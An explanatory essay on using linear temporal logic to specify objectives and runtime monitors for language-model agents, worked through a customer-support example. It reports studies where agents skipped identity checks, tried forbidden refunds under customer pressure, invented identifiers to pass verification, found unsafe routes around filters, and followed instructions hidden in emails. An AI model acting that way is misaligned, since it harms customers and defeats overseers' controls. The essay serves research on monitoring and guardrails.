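# What linear temporal logic can and cannot express as an objective for AI agents

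## How a temporal formula becomes an agent's objective

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for statements about events over time, such as that something never happens, that it eventually happens, or that one thing happens before another. Computer scientists developed it to check programs. Researchers have since used its formulas to instruct artificial agents, first robots and programs that learn by trial and error, and more recently language models that act through software tools. An agent with an LTL formula as its objective should act to make the formula true or, when chance affects the outcome, to maximize the probability that it is true.

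In *The Temporal Logic of Programs*, Pnueli (1977) sought a definition of correctness for programs that never finish. In the theory of the time, correctness depended on a program's output when it stopped, but an operating system is meant to keep running and has no final output. Pnueli proposed judging such a program by its whole endless execution, and identified two kinds of property: invariance, where something holds throughout, and eventuality, where one event always leads to a later one. His example of an eventuality was an operating system that grants every request, which he wrote, in slightly different notation, as `G(p → F q)`, "whenever p, then eventually q". In *AgentLTL*, Elkoussy and Perez (2026) use the same pattern, `G(search → F cite)`, to require a language model to follow every search with a citation.

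Pnueli used only "always" and "eventually". Leslie Lamport recalled in *The Temporal Logic of Actions* (1991) that these were not enough to describe programs completely, and that later, richer logics added "next" and "until". Pnueli had also deliberately left out some matters, including who should get a resource first when two users ask for it and how long a response takes. "Until" can express the order of service, but whether an answer after ten seconds is worse than one after ten milliseconds is a different kind of question that still arises.

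Pnueli had already remarked that his framework covered programs that drive robots, so the step from programs to agents was short. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues) describes a typical formula in robot planning, which requires the robot always to avoid obstacles and eventually to reach all its targets. Standard exercises in reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from the results of its own trials, translate just as easily. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) writes balancing a pole on a cart as `G up`, getting a car up a mountain as `F goal`, and swinging a pendulum up and holding it there as `F G up`. For language-model agents, *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies from 2022 to 2026 and found that temporal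 logic dominates the work on specifying what such agents may do.

### A support agent in six propositions

One example is a customer-support agent, a language model that reads customer accounts, answers requests and issues refunds. Six atomic propositions describe each step of a run. These are basic statements that are either true or false at that step: `request` (a customer's request arrives), `answer` (the agent answers), `verify` (an identity check succeeds), `refund` (the agent issues a refund), `leak` (private data reaches someone with no right to it) and `notify` (the agent informs the affected customer). A trace is the infinite sequence recording which propositions are true at each step of one run.

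Existing agents do break rules about order. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses τ-bench, a benchmark in which simulated customers deal with a retail agent. The shop's policy requires the agent to confirm the customer's identity before doing anything else. In one test, a customer wanted to return a digital camera, and an agent running under a guardrail called DynaGuard immediately looked up the order and disclosed its details without identifying the customer. The same look-up would have been correct one step after an identity check, so the violation can't be detected by examining that call alone.

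LTL builds formulas out of atomic propositions with "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and five temporal operators:

$$\varphi ::= p \mid \neg\varphi \mid \varphi\wedge\varphi \mid \varphi\vee\varphi \mid \mathsf{X}\,\varphi \mid \mathsf{G}\,\varphi \mid \mathsf{F}\,\varphi \mid \varphi\,\mathsf{U}\,\varphi \mid \varphi\,\mathsf{W}\,\varphi$$

Here $p$ stands for any atomic proposition, and the line means that an atomic proposition is a formula and that applying any of the operators to formulas gives another formula. The arrow in `φ → ψ`, "if φ then ψ", abbreviates `¬φ ∨ ψ`. Whether a formula holds depends on the step from which one looks. With the steps numbered from 0:

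- `p` holds at step i if p is true at that step.
- `X φ` (next) holds at i if φ holds at i + 1.
- `G φ` (always) holds at i if φ holds at i and at every later step.
- `F φ` (eventually) holds at i if φ holds at i or at some later step.
- `φ U ψ` (until) holds at i if ψ holds at some step j, with j equal to i or later, and φ holds at every step from i up to but not including j.
- `φ W ψ` (weak until) holds at i if `φ U ψ` does, or if `G φ` does.

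A trace satisfies a formula if the formula holds at step 0. Some temporal operators can be defined from others. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (Shao, 2025) starts from X and U and defines `F φ` as `true U φ` and `G φ` as `¬F ¬φ`. The difference between U and W is easy to overlook, but it changes what the agent must do. `¬refund U verify` requires the agent to verify somebody eventually, even if nobody ever wants a refund, while `¬refund W verify` only forbids refunds before the check.

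Now suppose a run of the support agent goes as follows, with the last two steps repeating for ever:

{request}, {verify}, {refund}, {answer}, then {request}, {answer}, {request}, {answer}, …

The trace satisfies `¬refund W verify`. `verify` is first true at step 1, so j = 1 in the definition of "until" and `¬refund` has to hold only at step 0. It does, because there is no refund at that step. The refund at step 2 doesn't affect the result.

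The formula `G(request → F answer)`, every request eventually gets an answer, takes more work, because G ranges over infinitely many steps. The loop makes this manageable. From step 4 on the trace looks the same every two steps, so whatever holds at steps 4 and 5 holds for good. One works from the inside out:

| Step | True at this step | `F answer` | `request → F answer` |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | request | true (step 3) | true |
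| 1 | verify | true (step 3) | true, no request |
| 2 | refund | true (step 3) | true, no request |
| 3 | answer | true (step 3) | true, no request |
| 4, 6, 8, … | request | true (one step on) | true |
| 5, 7, 9, … | answer | true (same step) | true, no request |

The last column is true in every row, so the formula holds. With X in place of F, it would fail because the request at step 0 has no answer at step 1. If the agent had issued the refund at step 1 and run the check at step 2, `¬refund W verify` would be false, but the formula about answers would still be true.

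The verification rule doesn't specify which customer was checked, so one successful check of anyone unlocks every refund from then on. Working systems fix this by attaching data to the propositions. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a travel-booking agent that must check the distance before it books. *MENTOR* tracks each route separately, so a check for Toronto–Chicago doesn't permit a booking for Toronto–Montreal. The support agent would likewise need one copy of the formula per customer.

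### States, policies and rewards

A trace contains only what the propositions record. The agent's world contains more, and its standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a starting state, and a probability for each next state given the current state and action. For the support agent, a state might consist of the conversation so far, the database contents and the last tool call. The actions are messages and tool calls, and the probabilities cover what customers write and whether the tools work. Nobody could write down these probabilities for a real support desk, so learning methods sample from them through interaction instead.

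An agent's policy is a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action, based on the history of states and actions so far. A language model that reads the whole conversation and then produces a tool call fits this definition.

A labelling function connects the MDP to the logic. It maps each state to the set of atomic propositions that are true there, which turns a run through the states into a trace. Much of the practical difficulty is in the labelling. A log of tool calls shows whether `refund` is true, but a person or a program has to judge whether a message amounts to a `leak`. Anand and colleagues use a second language model to turn free text from tools into labelled events. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) allows only deterministic tests, such as whether an argument matches a pattern. With either method, the objective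 `G ¬leak` rules out only events labelled `leak`, so a leak that the labelling misses doesn't violate it.

The usual alternative to a formula is a reward function, which assigns a number to each state. The agent maximises the expected sum of these numbers along the run, with later ones counting for less:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{i} R(s_i), \qquad 0<\gamma<1.$$

An LTL formula also assigns a number to a run, as Yang and colleagues set it up, but only one number for the whole of it: 1 if the trace satisfies the formula, 0 if not. The average of this number over all the runs that a policy can produce is the satisfaction probability,

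$$V^{\pi} = P_{\pi}\big(L(s_0)L(s_1)L(s_2)\ldots \models \varphi\big),$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, $L$ the labelling function and $\models$ means "satisfies".

### A constraint on every run, or a probability to maximise

People use formulas as objectives in two ways, which can lead to different evaluations of the same policy. A formula can be a constraint that every possible run must meet. *Formal Foundations of Agentic Business Process Management* (2026) takes this approach, interpreting an agent's goal as the set of strategies that make the formula true for every environment behaviour the process rules permit. Alternatively, the agent can maximize the probability of satisfying the formula.

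Suppose the support agent needs a database to answer, each query fails independently with probability 0.1, and the agent retries until one succeeds. The probability that the first n queries all fail is 0.1ⁿ, which approaches 0 as n grows, so the policy satisfies `F answer` with probability 1. It still violates the constraint, because the model contains a run in which every query fails. Now suppose instead that the database is permanently down with probability 0.1. No policy meets the constraint, so the constraint can't help choose between policies. Satisfaction probability still ranks a policy that reaches 0.9 above one that never queries.

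For language-model agents, the constraint is usually a filter on tool calls. Anand and colleagues compile the rules into a game between agent and environment, block any call that breaks a rule immediately or makes a later violation unavoidable, and let the agent choose freely among the rest. Kamath and colleagues, who use their own rule language instead of LTL, check calls while the model is still generating them and steer it towards a permitted one. On their benchmarks, the share of behaviour that conformed to the policy rose from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. The share of tasks completed within the rules also rose slightly, from 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5.

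Filters do not always work so well. Dantas and colleagues review a τ-bench study in which the filter stopped 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than one task in twenty correctly and without a breach, because they found other unsafe ways to continue. Anand and colleagues observed agents that repeatedly proposed the same blocked call. Part of the problem is that an agent can satisfy the formulas without finishing the task. An agent that does nothing satisfies `¬refund W verify`, and an agent in the travel example could check the distance and then stop without breaking any prohibition. Anand and colleagues therefore use F to add an obligation that a booking must eventually succeed. They also advise the agent on how to fulfil this obligation and do not let the session end until the agent has done so.

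Elkoussy and Perez use one set of rules for two purposes. The rules gate tool calls while the agent works, and in training the agent earns a reward for the weighted share of rules that its trace obeys. A small model trained this way gained 38 percentage points in accuracy and 17.5 in compliance on procedures not included in its training. The reward adds up yes-or-no verdicts on many separate formulas rather than measuring a satisfaction probability. It therefore gives partial credit, which a single formula never does.

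### Memory

With a reward for each state, the agent can act optimally by looking at the current state alone. Yang and colleagues point out that this is not so for LTL in general. Consider

`F refund ∧ G(refund → X G ¬refund)`,

which is true if the agent issues exactly one refund. Let the agent sit at an order screen where it can either refund or wait, and let the same screen come back, looking just as before, once a refund has gone through. A policy that sees only the screen must refund with the same probability r each time. If r is 0 it never refunds. If r is anything more, then over an endless run it is certain to refund again and again. The satisfaction probability is 0 for every choice of r, whereas a policy that can remember having paid reaches 1.

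The agent only has to remember which of three situations it is in: no refund yet, one refund, or too many. A small automaton can track this by starting in "none yet", moving on by one whenever it reads `refund` in the trace, and never leaving "too many". The trace satisfies the formula if the automaton is in "one" infinitely often, an acceptance condition named after the logician Büchi. When the automaton is combined with the MDP, each state becomes a pair of screen and automaton state. The best policy then needs no further history, because it can issue a refund in "none yet" and wait in "one".

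Every LTL formula has an automaton of one of these kinds. In *MENTOR*, for example, each state of the game graph stores what the rest of the run still has to satisfy. After the first refund, all that remains of the formula above is `G ¬refund`. No deterministic automaton with Büchi's rule exists for `F G up`, because such an automaton would have to detect when the pendulum has gone up for the last time. Shao uses automata that can guess at such points, and turns each guess into an extra action for the agent.

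As Alur and colleagues describe it, most research on learning from LTL formulas translates the formula into an automaton, combines the automaton with the MDP, attaches rewards that roughly track acceptance, and runs an ordinary learning algorithm. Matching rewards to acceptance raises some difficulties, which belong in the comparison of formulas with rewards.

### Traces that end

All this assumes that traces are infinite, which is nearly true of a support service. A single chat ends, however, and recent systems for language-model agents mostly use LTL on finite traces (LTLf), which De Giacomo and Vardi set out in 2013 in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*. The operators keep their meanings, except that every step they refer to has to exist, so `F answer` now means an answer before the chat closes. The last step has no next one, so *LeanLTL* (2025) distinguishes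 a strong "next", which is false there, from a weak "next", which is true. In the scheme of Xiao and colleagues, a request without a response leaves `G(request → F answer)` open while the session lasts and violated once it ends. The automaton is also simpler, since it accepts or rejects according to the state in which it stops. But LTLf loses some distinctions. On an infinite trace, `G F answer` means that answers never stop coming, and `F G answer` means that from some point on every step is an answer. On a finite trace, both mean that the last step is an answer. Padding a finite trace with an "end" event that repeats forever does not always make the infinite-trace semantics give the same result, though De Giacomo, De Masellis and Montali note in *Reasoning on LTL on Finite Traces* that earlier writers had wrongly assumed it did. For example, `G(request ∨ answer)` may hold all through a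 chat and then fail in the padding, where neither proposition is true.

### What "cannot express" can mean

Someone who complains that LTL cannot express a goal may have quite different things in mind.

An objective may have no formula that picks out the right set of traces. Suppose the refunds so far must never outnumber the identity checks so far. Every trace either meets this rule or breaks it, but no LTL formula over the six propositions is true of exactly the traces that meet it, because the gap between the two counts can grow without limit and the automaton for a formula has only finitely many states. Xiao and colleagues handle simpler numerical rules, such as a cap on the number of calls, by keeping a counter outside the formula and supplying the result of the comparison as a proposition.

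A formula can pick out the right traces and still not distinguish better from worse among the traces that satisfy it, or among those that violate it. `G(request → F answer)` is true whether customers wait one step or a thousand. `G ¬leak` is false whether a trace has one leak or a leak at every step. If an agent maximises the probability of satisfying `G ¬leak`, then after the first leak every continuation has value 0, and the objective gives the agent no reason to prevent a second.

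Finally, a requirement may concern how often something happens across many runs. A company might accept a leak in at most one run in a thousand. LTL cannot express this limit, because an LTL formula is true or false of a single run. Other logics can, such as probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL). Maximising the probability of satisfying `G ¬leak` does not ensure that the limit is met, because the objective is the same whether the highest achievable probability is 0.9999 or 0.6. Shao regards stated probabilities as less useful in reinforcement learning, where the aim is already to make the probability as high as possible, but a company that has promised its regulator a specific limit has to meet it.

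## Safety: what must never happen

Once the support agent has sent one customer's address to another, nothing it does later can make `G ¬leak` true. A prefix, or finite beginning of a trace, is bad for a formula if every continuation of it violates the formula. The trace up to and including that message is therefore a bad prefix for `G ¬leak`. Computer scientists call a formula a safety property if every trace that violates it has a bad prefix, so `G ¬leak` is a safety property.

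`G ¬leak` passes this test. A trace that violates it has a leak at some step i, and every continuation of the trace up to step i contains that leak. `¬refund W verify` also passes. A trace violates it when a refund occurs at some step i and no check has succeeded at or before step i. Every continuation of the trace up to step i also violates the formula, even if a check succeeds later.

Replacing W with U in the support agent's rule gives `¬refund U verify`, which also requires a check to occur and is therefore not a safety property. If nobody ever wants a refund and the agent never checks anyone, the formula is false of that run. But no prefix of the run is bad, because a check could still come next and make the formula true. The formula combines the safety property `¬refund W verify` with the liveness property `F verify`, and every LTL formula can be split into a safety part and a liveness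 part in this way. Xiao and colleagues use both forms. In a list of rules that their system can enforce, they write "refund only after a policy check" as `(¬refund U check) ∨ G ¬refund`, which is equivalent to `¬refund W check`. Their main worked example uses the stronger form, which also requires the approval to occur.

### Catching a breach as it happens

A violation of a safety property becomes certain at a definite step. A monitor, meaning a program that reads the trace as it grows, can therefore hold each proposed action, check whether it would complete a bad prefix, and refuse it if so. The computer scientist Fred Schneider described this kind of enforcement for security policies in 2000, and Xiao and colleagues adapt it to tool calls. They also prove that, under their assumptions about the environment, a later audit of the complete trace finds a violation of a safety property exactly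 when a live monitor would have found a bad prefix. For `¬refund U verify`, the two can disagree. In the quiet run, the monitor finds no bad prefix, but the audit finds a violation once the session has ended.

Blocking works only if the agent's own action completes the bad prefix. When a tool returns another customer's record that the agent didn't request, the monitor can withhold the result from the agent, but it can't reverse anything the tool has already done.

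Recognising a bad prefix can also be harder than recognising a broken rule. Suppose the company promises a refund for every request but freezes all refunds after a leak. After a request and then a leak, the rest of the run would have to satisfy `F refund ∧ G ¬refund`, which is impossible. A monitor that only rewrites the remaining formula step by step, as Xiao and colleagues' does, may not detect the conflict until a refund occurs or the session ends. Kamath and colleagues instead use a logic solver to check, before each call, whether any compliant continuation exists.

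### Rules for tool calls

Kamath and colleagues' system, Agent-C, has a small rule language built on five predicates. `Before` requires an earlier call, `After` a later one, and `Seq` a particular sequence, while `Forall` and `Exists` constrain the arguments of calls. Their identity rule for the τ-bench shop allows `get_order_details` only if the agent has already successfully looked up a user by email and that user owns the order. Rules can also use data from the shop's database, for example to compare the destination of a refund with the original payment method. Agent-C translates the rules and the trace so far into first-order logic, which can express conditions on data as well as order, and passes both to the solver.

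They tested it on τ-bench's 115 retail and 50 airline tasks, and on 34 further tasks in which a simulated customer pushes for something forbidden. The baselines were AgentSpec, which uses hand-written triggers and conditions, DynaGuard, in which a second language model judges each call against the policy in English, and an agent with no guardrail. With the open-weight model Qwen3-32B on the retail tasks, the results were:

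| Guardrail | Followed the policy | Followed it and completed the task | Did the forbidden thing (adversarial tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% | 0% |
| AgentSpec | 84.1% | 37.4% | 2.0% |
| DynaGuard | 77.1% | 9.6% | 19.6% |
| None | 37.7% | 25.5% | 13.7% |

Stronger models also needed a guardrail. Without one, Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke the rules in 29.4% of the adversarial retail runs. In one test, a customer demanded a PayPal refund for an order paid by card, and the model tried to issue it against its instructions. Agent-C did not perform best in every test. On the airline tasks with Qwen3-32B, AgentSpec completed slightly more within the rules (38.7% against 35.8%). Agent-C also slowed the agent, increasing the average time per ordinary task from 333 to 480 seconds.

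Agent-C releases a call only if the solver finds a compliant continuation, so full conformance to the encoded rules is almost guaranteed by design. The 100% figures therefore mostly confirm that the software works. The completion rates are more informative, because blocking calls could have prevented the agent from finishing its tasks. Dantas and colleagues give the claim of 100% conformance in closed domains their lowest grade of certainty, since it rests on two studies in narrow settings.

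Xiao and colleagues' system, ContrAgent, uses LTL on finite traces for its rules and pairs each guarantee by the agent with an assumption about the agent's environment. For example, a contract might assume that a policy service supplies valid authorisations, and guarantee that the agent issues refunds only within the authorised limit. If the service fails, the monitor reports a failed assumption rather than a violation by the agent.

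The live test of ContrAgent used SOPBench, a set of customer-service tasks in seven domains. The operating procedure permits some of these tasks and forbids others. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and no written procedure, the agent completed 91% of permitted tasks but withheld only 32% of forbidden actions. With the procedure in the prompt, it withheld 94% of forbidden actions but completed only 64% of permitted tasks. ContrAgent stopped 98% of forbidden actions and let the agent complete 90% of permitted tasks. The gap between prompting and monitoring was wider for longer procedures. When a task had ten or more constraints, the prompted agent completed only 18% of permitted tasks. The gap was also wider with a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, where prompting stopped only 45% of forbidden actions and ContrAgent still stopped 98%.

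It is hard to say exactly how many such systems use LTL, because Dantas and colleagues count it together with related temporal logics. Some kind of temporal logic underlies 13 of their 38 studies, including four of the six they class as runtime monitors. Some later work uses richer languages. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) uses metric first-order temporal logic, which adds time limits and variables for data, and *Soteria* (2026) writes its specifications in first-order logic over the trace of tool calls. This is probably because real policies are about particular accounts and amounts, and plain LTL has no variables for them. The same problem led Kamath and colleagues to compare the user with the owner of the order.

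### Satisfaction by inaction

If only an action by the agent can break a rule, an agent that never acts will never break it. Most of the rules above are of this kind, so a useless agent can follow them perfectly. Some safety properties do require action. For example, a silent agent violates `G(request → X answer)` one step after the first request.

One of the baselines in the SOPBench test came close to this. It used a second language model to judge each call against the procedure. This guard matched ContrAgent on safety, stopping 98% of forbidden actions, but it let the agent complete only 24% of the permitted tasks.

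Blocking can also leave an agent stuck when it was trying to work. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), the τ-bench filter study that Dantas and colleagues review, reports that after nearly 85% of interventions the agent found no safe alternative and looped or stalled. Allowing more turns hardly helped. In a separate retail test, the success rate rose from 3.2% to 5.2% when the limit went from 15 turns to 30, then stayed flat up to 80. The models were small and open-weight, with 9 and 20 billion parameters, and stronger ones may recover more often. Kamath and colleagues' agents, which received another chance to generate a compliant call, did much better.

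An optimiser has the same problem. On `¬refund W verify`, an agent that does nothing scores as well as the best possible support agent. If every message carries even a small risk of a leak, it scores strictly higher on `G ¬leak` than any policy that keeps answering. The objective therefore needs something else that rewards the work, such as the obligation that Anand and colleagues add.

### What the propositions leave out

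A monitor relies on labels, which can be wrong. In one of Sah and colleagues' retail tasks, a customer who wanted to change a delivery address hesitated to share personal details and asked for another way to verify. The agent, running without a filter, called the identity look-up with an invented name, John Doe, and an invented postcode, 12345. The tool accepted them, the agent got into the account, and the benchmark scored the task as a success. Because `verify` is true in the trace, an LTL monitor enforcing `¬refund W verify` would have allowed a refund. With GPT-OSS-20B, the larger of the two models, fabricated or unsupported identifiers appeared in 93.7% of all retail episodes.

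Sah and colleagues propose rejecting any identifier that did not appear earlier in the session's records. The rule could then include a proposition that means "the agent didn't make this up". Under Kamath and colleagues' rule, an invented identity unlocks an order only if it happens to match the order's owner. Both repairs reduce what must be taken on trust, but neither establishes that the person typing is the order's owner.

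Sometimes violations go undetected because rules are missing, even though the labels are accurate. Xiao and colleagues replayed 5,435 recorded runs in which an agent had broken a SOPBench procedure, and their contracts caught 75.1% of them. When they supplied perfect values for the most influential proposition, whether the agent's main action had succeeded, the figure rose only to 75.4%. Nearly all the missed violations involved requirements that no contract covered.

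Other harms don't appear in the tool calls. Xiao and colleagues also replayed AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in emails, calendar entries and other text that the agent reads. Their rules cut the share of successful attacks across 22 models from 18.0% to 5.3%. Of the attacks that still succeeded, 82% involved no malicious tool call. Some only diverted the agent from its task, and others achieved their goal through its written reply. The support agent could likewise leak an address in an ordinary sentence that the labelling function fails to mark as a `leak`.

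### "Never" under constant risk

Blocking needs no probabilities. Trouble of another kind starts when an agent has to choose the policy most likely to satisfy `G ¬leak`, and no policy that keeps working is free of risk. If each step brings a leak with probability p, independently of the others, then

$$P(\text{no leak in the first } n \text{ steps}) = (1-p)^n.$$

With p at one in a million, the probability of no leak is about 0.37 after a million steps and 0.00005 after ten million. With p at one half, it falls below one in a million after 20 steps. Both probabilities tend to 0 as the number of steps grows, and this limit is the probability of satisfying `G ¬leak`. The two policies are therefore equally good under this objective, although the first typically runs for hundreds of thousands of steps without a leak and the second usually leaks within the first few.

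Maximising the satisfaction probability can even select the policy with a much higher risk of an early leak. When the risk changes over time, the probability of never leaking stays above 0 only if the risks at all the steps add up to a finite number and no single step is certain to leak. A policy with a risk of 1/4 at the first step, 1/9 at the second, 1/16 at the third and so on has leaked in 45% of runs after ten steps, but its probability of never leaking is 1/2. A policy with a constant risk of one in a million is more likely to be free of leaks at every point up to about step 693,000, but its probability of never leaking is 0, so it ranks lower. If the agent can switch itself off, doing so ranks above both policies, with a probability of 1. Adding `G F answer`, which requires the agent to keep answering, rules out switching off and leaves the constant-risk policies tied at 0.

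Theorem 7 in Alur and colleagues' paper, adapted from earlier work, states that safety objectives are not robust. They call an objective robust if any policy that is optimal in a model is nearly optimal in the true one, provided the error in the model's transition probabilities is small enough. Suppose the support agent can either `serve`, which leaves everything as it is and never leaks, or `migrate` to a new system that leaks at once and from then on. Serving forever satisfies `G ¬leak` with probability 1, and migrating satisfies it with probability 0.

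Now suppose the model is wrong by δ. It gives `serve` a chance δ of a permanent leak at each step, and `migrate` a chance δ of ending in a state where leaks are impossible. In this model, serving forever has value 0, by the calculation above, and migrating immediately has value δ, the best available. An agent that plans with this model will migrate, and in reality it will then certainly leak. This happens for every δ above 0, so a more accurate estimate doesn't help unless it is exact. The agent fails because its model assigns a positive probability to impossible events. A designer who knows for certain which transitions are impossible avoids this example, but few people know that about a language model talking to the public. This sensitivity to small errors also makes such objectives hard to learn from experience.

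### Horizons, waiting times and rates

One reply is that nobody needs "never", and that a more realistic measure would separate the careful policy from the reckless one. Several measures do, but most of them still choose `migrate` in the faulty model. With δ at one in a thousand:

| Measure | Risk of one in a million per step, against one half | Choice in the faulty model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of never leaking | 0 against 0 | migrate |
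| Probability of no leak in 1,000 steps | 0.999 against about 10⁻³⁰¹ | serve |
| Expected steps to the first leak | 1,000,000 against 2 | migrate |
| Long-run share of steps with a leak | one in a million against one half | migrate |

A finite horizon is the easiest change because LTL can still express it as `¬leak ∧ X ¬leak ∧ X X ¬leak`, and so on for as many steps as required. It suits a single chat, which ends anyway. But how long the horizon can be depends on how accurate the model is. In the example, `serve` looks better only up to about 6,900 steps. Beyond that, the estimated risk of serving has accumulated enough that migrating looks better again. A horizon of one chat also leaves out the total risk across chats. If a chat lasts 100 steps and each step has a one-in-a-million risk of a leak, the chance of a chat without a leak is 0.9999, but a million chats would still produce about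 100 leaks. Whether that is acceptable depends on a stated limit, which is a requirement about probabilities.

Any policy with some chance of never leaking has an infinite expected time to the first leak, so a policy with a 1% chance of never leaking ties with one that has a 99% chance. In the faulty model, `migrate` wins because its one-in-a-thousand chance of permanent safety makes its expected time infinite, while serving averages about a thousand clean steps. The satisfaction probability does distinguish between policies that have some chance of never leaking, so a designer could use the expected time only to break ties when that probability is 0. The expected time also ignores everything after the first leak.

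A breach rate counts later leaks, so it gives the agent a reason to prevent the second one. But a rate is hard to express in LTL. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for checking facts, notes that the past-looking form of LTL used in monitors cannot add up numbers, so a limit on the rate of false alarms over a moving window needs either a laborious finite encoding or a richer language. A rate measured over an infinite run is also no more robust than "never". Alur and colleagues' example applies to long-run averages too, because in the faulty model serving is certain to end in permanent leaking, while migrating does so only 999 times in 1,000.

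Alur and colleagues note that discounted rewards are robust. Suppose the agent earns 1 for each step without a leak, and each step counts 0.99 times as much as the one before. In the faulty model, serving is then worth about 91 and migrating about 1.1, so the agent serves. It does so because the distant future hardly counts. A leak a thousand steps away counts about 0.00004 times as much as a leak now, so the agent has a strong reason to postpone a leak but almost none to prevent one that is already far off.

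## Liveness and fairness: what must eventually happen or keep happening

An objective made only of prohibitions leaves the support agent free to do nothing. *A Hierarchy of Temporal Properties* (Manna and Pnueli, 1990) gives the classic case from programming, in which two processes share a resource and the specification forbids them to use it at the same time. Its writer has forgotten to add a liveness property, which is that a process that requests the resource must eventually get it. A program that never gives the resource to either process therefore meets the specification.

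*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) gives the standard definition, under which a property is a liveness property if every finite prefix can be continued into a run that satisfies the property. `F answer` qualifies because an answer can still come after any prefix. `G(request → F answer)` also qualifies, because after any prefix one answer can settle every open request, and no more requests need follow. The paper argues that no definition could be more permissive, because a prefix with no satisfying continuation would be a bad prefix, which would make the property partly a safety property. It also points out that the good thing need not be a single event. For `G F answer`, the good thing is an endless series of answers.

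A monitor that looks for bad prefixes will therefore never find one for a liveness property. However long a customer has waited, `F answer` can still come true. Yang and colleagues note that showing such a formula is false may require the entire infinite trace.

### Splitting a property in two

Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Given a property P, the safety part contains every trace that has no bad prefix for P, and the liveness part contains every trace in P plus every trace that has a bad prefix. A trace in both parts has no bad prefix, so it must be in P. The second part is a liveness property because every finite prefix has a continuation in it. If the prefix is bad for P, all its continuations are in the liveness part, and if it isn't, at least one continuation is in P.

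Take `a U b`. A prefix is bad if it reaches a step where neither a nor b is true before b has ever been true. The traces without such a prefix are those that satisfy `a W b`, and they include the traces where a holds forever and b never comes. Adding `F b` removes exactly those, which gives

$$a\,\mathsf{U}\,b \;=\; (a\,\mathsf{W}\,b)\wedge \mathsf{F}\,b.$$

`F b` is simpler and stronger than the liveness part that the proof constructs, so the split isn't unique. For `¬refund U verify`, the constructed part is already satisfied once a refund has gone out before verification, while `F verify` still requires a check. The difference doesn't matter to an agent that only maximises the probability of the whole formula, because the early refund has already violated it. But a company might enforce the halves separately, with a filter for the safety half and a reward for the liveness half, and then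 `F verify` gives the agent a reason to run the check even after an early refund.

Their second theorem is odder. Provided there are at least two possible states, every property is also the intersection of two *liveness* properties. `G ¬leak`, for example, is equivalent to

`F G ¬leak ∧ (G ¬leak ∨ F G leak)`.

Any prefix can be extended to satisfy the first half, if leaks stop from then on, or the second, if leaks keep happening forever. Only a trace with no leaks satisfies both. The example is artificial, but it shows that a list of promises can amount to a prohibition even when no single promise can be broken at a definite moment. Someone who writes an objective as a list therefore has to check the conjunction as well as each item.

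### Once, again and again, and from some point on

"Something good eventually happens" covers goals that differ a great deal in practice. Manna and Pnueli sorted properties by how often the good thing occurs: always (safety), at least once (guarantee), infinitely often (recurrence), or continuously from some point on (persistence). Combinations of safety and guarantee properties form a further class, obligation, and combinations of recurrence and persistence properties form the widest class, reactivity. Apart from safety, the classes look like this for the support agent:

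| Class | Typical form | A goal for the agent | What the formula still allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | `F p` | `F notify`: inform the customer at some point | silence ever after |
| Obligation | `F p → F q` | `F leak → F notify`: if data ever leaks, send a notice | one notice for many leaks |
| Recurrence | `G F p` | `G F answer`: never stop answering for good | gaps of any length |
| Persistence | `F G p` | `F G ¬leak`: leaks stop for good at some point | any finite number of leaks |
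| Reactivity | `G F p → G F q` | `G F request → G F answer` | ignoring any finite number of requests |

In these forms, p and q can be any statements about the present and the past. `G(request → F answer)` is therefore a recurrence formula, because it holds exactly when there are infinitely many steps at which no request is pending. The hierarchy covers all of LTL, because every LTL formula is equivalent to a conjunction of reactivity formulas.

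A guarantee property is not always a liveness property. For example, `¬refund U verify` is a guarantee property because a finite prefix can settle that it is true, but it is not a liveness property because a refund before the check settles that it is false. A property's class also affects which kind of automaton can serve as the agent's memory. According to *Exploring the temporal hierarchy of Manna & Pnueli*, a manual page for the LTL toolkit Spot, the recurrence properties are exactly those with a deterministic Büchi automaton. The pendulum goal `F G up` has no such automaton because it is a persistence property outside that class.

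The same page classifies 55 specification patterns that Dwyer and colleagues published in 1998. Of these, 37 are safety properties, 12 are recurrence properties, and only three fall outside the recurrence class. The patterns come from program verification, so they are weak evidence about what people want from agents, but they suggest that people who write specifications need only a small part of the hierarchy.

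Responding to a request can be formalised in several ways, which require very different things of an agent. `request → F answer` covers only a request at step 0. `F request → F(request ∧ F answer)` requires that, if a request ever occurs, at least one request has an answer at the same step or later. `G(request → F answer)` covers every request. `G F request → G F answer` lets the agent ignore a million requests, provided that it answers infinitely often if the requests never stop. Manna and Pnueli remark that no reasonable program would wait to see whether requests continue forever, and that anyone implementing this formula should sincerely try to answer them all. That is sensible advice to a programmer, but an optimiser given only the formula has no reason to follow it.

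### How long, and how often

`G(request → F answer)` sets no limit on waiting, so an answer after a million steps satisfies it as well as an answer after one. A single answer also meets the requirement for every earlier request. If fifty customers write in and the agent then replies only to the last, `F answer` holds at all fifty requests. A separate copy of the formula for each customer prevents this.

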